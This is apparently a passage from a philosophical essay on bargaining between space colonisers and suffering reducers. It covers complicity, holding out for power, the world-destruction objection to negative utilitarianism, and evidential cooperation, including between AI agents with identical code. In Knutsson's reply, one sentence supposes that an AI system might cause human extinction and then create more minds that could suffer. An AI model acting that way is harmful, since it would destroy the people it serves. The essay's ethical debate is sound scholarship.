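| Happiness too, with a weight of 10,000 on suffering | Accept | Refuse |
| Never taking part in wrongdoing | May refuse | May refuse |

The weights refer to the earlier illustration, in which a region produces 1,000 units of happiness. Meeting the conditions takes ten regions' worth of output, so the builders would produce 90,000 units of happiness alongside the 25 units of suffering. Anyone who gives suffering a weight below 3,600 would prefer that to an empty universe. Under a bare division, the limit was 1,000, so people with weights between 1,000 and 3,600 would prefer an empty universe to a bare division but not to one that meets the conditions.

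### Taking part in a wrong

Signing could make the reducers complicit in what the builders do. A bare division could too, but here the reducers would also be giving the builders land in exchange. Someone might object that the builders wrong the beings they allow to suffer, and that helping to arrange a wrong is wrong even if it makes the wrong smaller, because the victims never agreed to suffer so that the total could be lower.

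One reply is that refusing would not help them and would add an expected 65 units of suffering. The additional victims could complain that the reducers had put their own innocence ahead of preventing suffering. The agreement could also limit suffering without approving of any that falls below the limit, and leave the reducers free to criticise the builders and campaign for a lower limit.

This reply is less convincing for the ten regions the reducers hand over. Those regions would otherwise have been empty, so anyone who suffered there would suffer partly because the reducers gave them up. Knowing that fewer people suffer elsewhere would be little comfort to them. The reducers could avoid this by insisting that their ten regions be among those the builders run without suffering. If complying is equally hard in every region, the builders lose nothing by agreeing.

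An emphasis on character does not necessarily favour refusal either. Vinding suggests in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that we may want to live among people who are both compassionate and effective at reducing suffering. A person with both virtues might sign with great regret, but seems unlikely to reject the offer just to avoid complicity. None of this will persuade someone who believes in an absolute rule against complicity, but they can decline to sign without trying to stop the other reducers.

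### Holding out for more power

The reducers might get better terms later if more people come to share their concerns. Tomasik expects this to happen with concern for animals. He says moral beliefs, unlike share prices, do not follow a random walk. He compares a young movement to a start-up whose founders have to decide whether to sell, and whose value should reflect its potential as well as its present size.

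His example also shows the risk. In 2010, Google offered to buy the discount company Groupon for $5.75 billion. Groupon refused, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below the offer.

If the reducers' share of power doubled to 20%, they could limit suffering to about 8 units instead of 25 on the same terms. Whether waiting makes sense depends on what happens if their share shrinks instead.

| Reducers' share of power if waiting goes badly | Suffering left in that case | Chance of doubling needed to justify waiting |
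|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 33% |
| 1% | 40 | 47% |
| None | 100 | 82% |

A party needs some power to obtain the ban on extreme suffering, which does most of the good, but even 1% would be enough. The reducers should therefore worry much more about losing their place in the negotiations than about losing some of their influence.

The reducers may not have to wait to benefit from expected growth. If both sides think the reducers' share is equally likely to double or stay the same, they could sign a deal now that treats it as 15%. That would leave about 17 units, the same as the reducers would expect from waiting. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, and each may sincerely believe that its own share will grow.

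Growing concern for animals may also help the reducers less than they hope. Many of the new supporters might want happy animals in every region, and would bargain alongside the builders once farming and predation were under control.

Waiting also assumes that negotiations will continue. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and welfarists, the two sides race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values everywhere. After that, a movement gains nothing from having doubled in size. The same is true if the builders launch their probes before the parties agree on conditions.

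### Whether competition favours indifference

Another reason to settle early is that people who care about suffering might lose influence once expansion starts. Jim Buhler's essay *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* starts from the simple premise that those who value space expansion more will expand more. Buhler also raises the harder question of how strong this effect is.

Applied to suffering, the argument is that before concerned settlers expand, they need to check their software for suffering, plan for conflicts with rivals and guard against changes in their own values. Indifferent settlers can skip most of this. If concerned settlers fell 2% further behind everyone else at each of 100 stages of expansion, their share would shrink from 10% to about 1.5%.

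Concerned people could instead join an expedition run by indifferent people and urge its leaders to take precautions. But they would slow the expedition down, and the leaders might replace them with people who complained less. They also couldn't postpone the precautions until after the race, as Shulman's Eudaimonians postpone creating happiness.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* gives a reason to expect a weaker effect. It argues that people are generally lazy rather than evil, so they will cause suffering only where that saves them effort. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so better technology should gradually eliminate it. If this is right, concerned settlers would rarely have to choose between speed and kindness, though competition would still favour indifference where suffering does help.

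A division agreed before the race begins would protect the reducers from much of this pressure by fixing everyone's share. Competition between rival groups within a region could still favour indifference. A small consolation is that there will be little reason to use suffering as a threat if hardly anyone in the far future cares about it.

### Opposing expansion altogether

Strict negative utilitarians would prefer an empty universe to any of these agreements. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that even a hopeful plan for space should worry them, because more computing power makes it easier to create suffering on an astronomical scale and no precaution can eliminate that risk.

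This doesn't mean they should reject the builders' offer and campaign against expansion. A successful campaign would prevent all suffering in the 100 regions, but if it failed, the builders might settle all of them without conditions and cause 100 units of suffering. The campaign would need more than a 75% chance of success to be better than an offer that leaves 25 units. Very few people think they have anywhere near that chance of permanently stopping everyone from leaving the solar system.

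The regions might not stay empty if humans stayed on Earth, either. Knutsson notes that other civilisations could settle space if humans don't, and might cause more suffering. If there were more than a 25% chance that an equally careless civilisation would fill the same 100 regions, the reducers should prefer the builders' offer even to a guarantee that humans would stay on Earth.

In his essay for CLR, Tomasik encourages people to make an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, rather than work to ensure that it happens. Suffering reducers who follow this advice would sign a good agreement without helping to build the probes.

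### The world-destruction objection

The builders may hesitate to sign anything with people who would prefer an empty universe. This is a practical version of the standard objection to negative utilitarianism, which Smart made famous in English but the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised against his own view in 1955. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because this would involve little suffering compared with everyday life. Most people want humanity to continue because they see something positive in it, and Ord points out that a strict negative utilitarian cannot give this reason.

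Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, is just as vulnerable. He imagines a paradise without suffering, where someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings. Under traditional utilitarianism, this would be right. Knutsson finds such killing worse than killing to prevent suffering, since people more readily accept killing when it prevents serious harm, as when police shoot someone about to commit murder.

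He also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and nobody would be left to help them. If an AI system caused the extinction, it might create far more minds that could suffer. But he admits there are considerations on both sides, and concludes only that nobody has shown negative utilitarianism to be more vulnerable than its rival. He also rejects the reply that good utilitarians should train themselves never to kill, because even if they did, the theory would still imply that killing everyone was right in some cases.

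This is a good answer to a traditional utilitarian who thinks the objection applies only to other people. It is a much weaker answer to someone who rejects both theories, or to builders who simply want to survive, because learning that a third party might also have a reason to kill them will not make them feel safer.

Vinding responds to Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Ord's real target is the idea that suffering matters more than happiness, and Vinding points out that people can hold this idea along with values that forbid destroying the world. Vinding also cites Teo Ajantaival, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, who distinguishes what a theory implies in a thought experiment from what it implies in practice. In an earlier reply, Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord for making strong claims without enough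 caveats.

Some philosophers have changed the theory instead. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life, basing it on needs rather than pleasure and pain.

Many suffering-focused people could honestly tell the builders that their values forbid mass killing. Strict negative utilitarians could offer only practical reasons against it, and the builders might fear that those reasons would change. They could make their promise not to kill more credible by accepting the same inspectors and enforcers they demand for everyone else.

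### Why suffering reducers favour cooperation

Suffering-focused writers have several practical reasons to cooperate. Tomasik draws on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When players meet repeatedly, cooperating can benefit them both. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, successful strategies started by cooperating, answered betrayal with betrayal, and returned to cooperation when the other side did. Tomasik advises suffering reducers to make the first offer, give some help to supporters of all other values in proportion to their power, and temporarily withdraw that help from anyone who doesn't reciprocate.

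This works best before the final division. Tomasik describes the race for the first general AI as a game with no second round, though he adds that the rivals have many chances to cooperate along the way.

Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, worries more about the effects of hostility. The most worrying s-risks may be those in which someone causes suffering deliberately, and these probably result mostly from conflict or hatred. If suffering reducers needlessly provoke other people, their values may become a target for revenge, and few others care enough about those values to protect them. They would also waste much existing sympathy, since most people would support preventing intense suffering if it took only a trivial sacrifice.

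Uncertainty about ethics is a further reason to avoid force. Suffering could be ended by destroying all the builders' regions or by getting the builders to run them painlessly. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prefer either result. But if there is even a small chance that happiness matters, or that killing wrongs its victims, the painless regions are much better. Someone who is only 90% sure of negative utilitarianism should therefore choose them, even if this makes it slightly more likely that some suffering remains.

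Tomasik and Vinding set somewhat different limits on compromise. Tomasik accepts that power has to determine the terms, and says that compromise matters "even when you don't care in the slightest" about the other side's goals. Vinding also wants compromise, but warns that people can become too accommodating because they fear confrontation or want to fit in. He thinks the reducers should keep defending victims of extreme suffering and may have good reason not to cooperate with aggressive opponents. For the builders' offer, this suggests being flexible about land and ordinary discomfort but very stubborn about the ban on extreme suffering.

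### Cooperation with similar agents elsewhere

Another argument for cooperating applies even if no one nearby returns the favour. It extends the idea of evidential cooperation, in which an owner's choice is evidence about what similar owners will choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) starts with two AI agents that run identical code and play a prisoner's dilemma without any contact. If one cooperates, it can be almost certain that the other will too. A large or infinite universe probably contains many civilisations we will never meet, and some of their members may reason very much as we do. If they have different values, everyone could gain by giving some weight to everyone else's values.

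Treutlein's model gives the expected value of a policy to a person as:

u₀ + (n − 1) × Σ p(t) × u(t)

Here u₀ is what the person achieves at home, n is the number of civilisations, p(t) is the chance that another civilisation's decision-makers are of type t, and u(t) is how much agents of that type achieve, judged by this person's values. When n is very large, what happens at home hardly matters. Cooperation is worthwhile if the expected gain from the help of agents with other values is greater than the expected loss from concessions by agents of the person's own type.

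Suppose a reducer who cooperates prevents three fewer units of suffering, while each cooperating agent with other values prevents one more. If 20% of similar agents are reducers, reducers gain 0.8 units and lose 0.6 per civilisation, so they should cooperate. If 40% are reducers, they gain 0.6 and lose 1.2, so they shouldn't. Treutlein also finds that, when the value of resources rises with their square root, halving the believed chance of meeting the other type cuts the gains from trade to roughly a quarter.

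Under this approach, suffering reducers would be more generous than ordinary bargaining requires. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor suggests helping other value systems a lot when that takes little, and not harming them for small gains. A reducer who followed this rule would not stop others from creating a region full of happy people to prevent a few headaches, even if they could offer nothing in return. Knutsson uses similar reasoning against world destruction. Someone who decided to kill everyone on Earth would have evidence that similar agents elsewhere were also doing things that others find appalling, including things that would appal a negative utilitarian.

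The argument may also weaken the case for holding out. Treutlein reports Oesterheld's suggestion that campaigning for one's own values is evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, so the efforts may cancel out. If so, the reducers should spend less time gaining supporters and more time finding terms that suit both sides. But Tomasik thinks honest moral persuasion can benefit everyone, because open-minded people want to hear good arguments.

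Gloor warns that people with unusual values could lose from a careless version of this cooperation. If everyone supports only the most popular projects, nobody helps those who don't benefit from them. Reducers who always supported space settlement for the common good would have little reason to expect distant agents to look for ways to prevent suffering. They should support popular projects when they are especially well placed to do so, and otherwise look for neglected values they could promote.

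All this rests on several uncertain assumptions. The universe must contain enough similar decision-makers who have different values and care about what happens far beyond their own civilisation. One must also accept that what a choice reveals can be a reason to make it, even if the choice causes nothing. Treutlein adds that nobody knows what to treat as the no-agreement outcome when the parties never negotiate, and that some groups might do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves.

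Gloor calls his discussion highly speculative and is not convinced that the idea should strongly affect what people do. He also doubts that people on Earth reason similarly enough for one person's choice to be strong evidence of another's. A builder who rejected the theory could pretend to believe it and then break the agreement, so the reducers would still need enforcers in every region.
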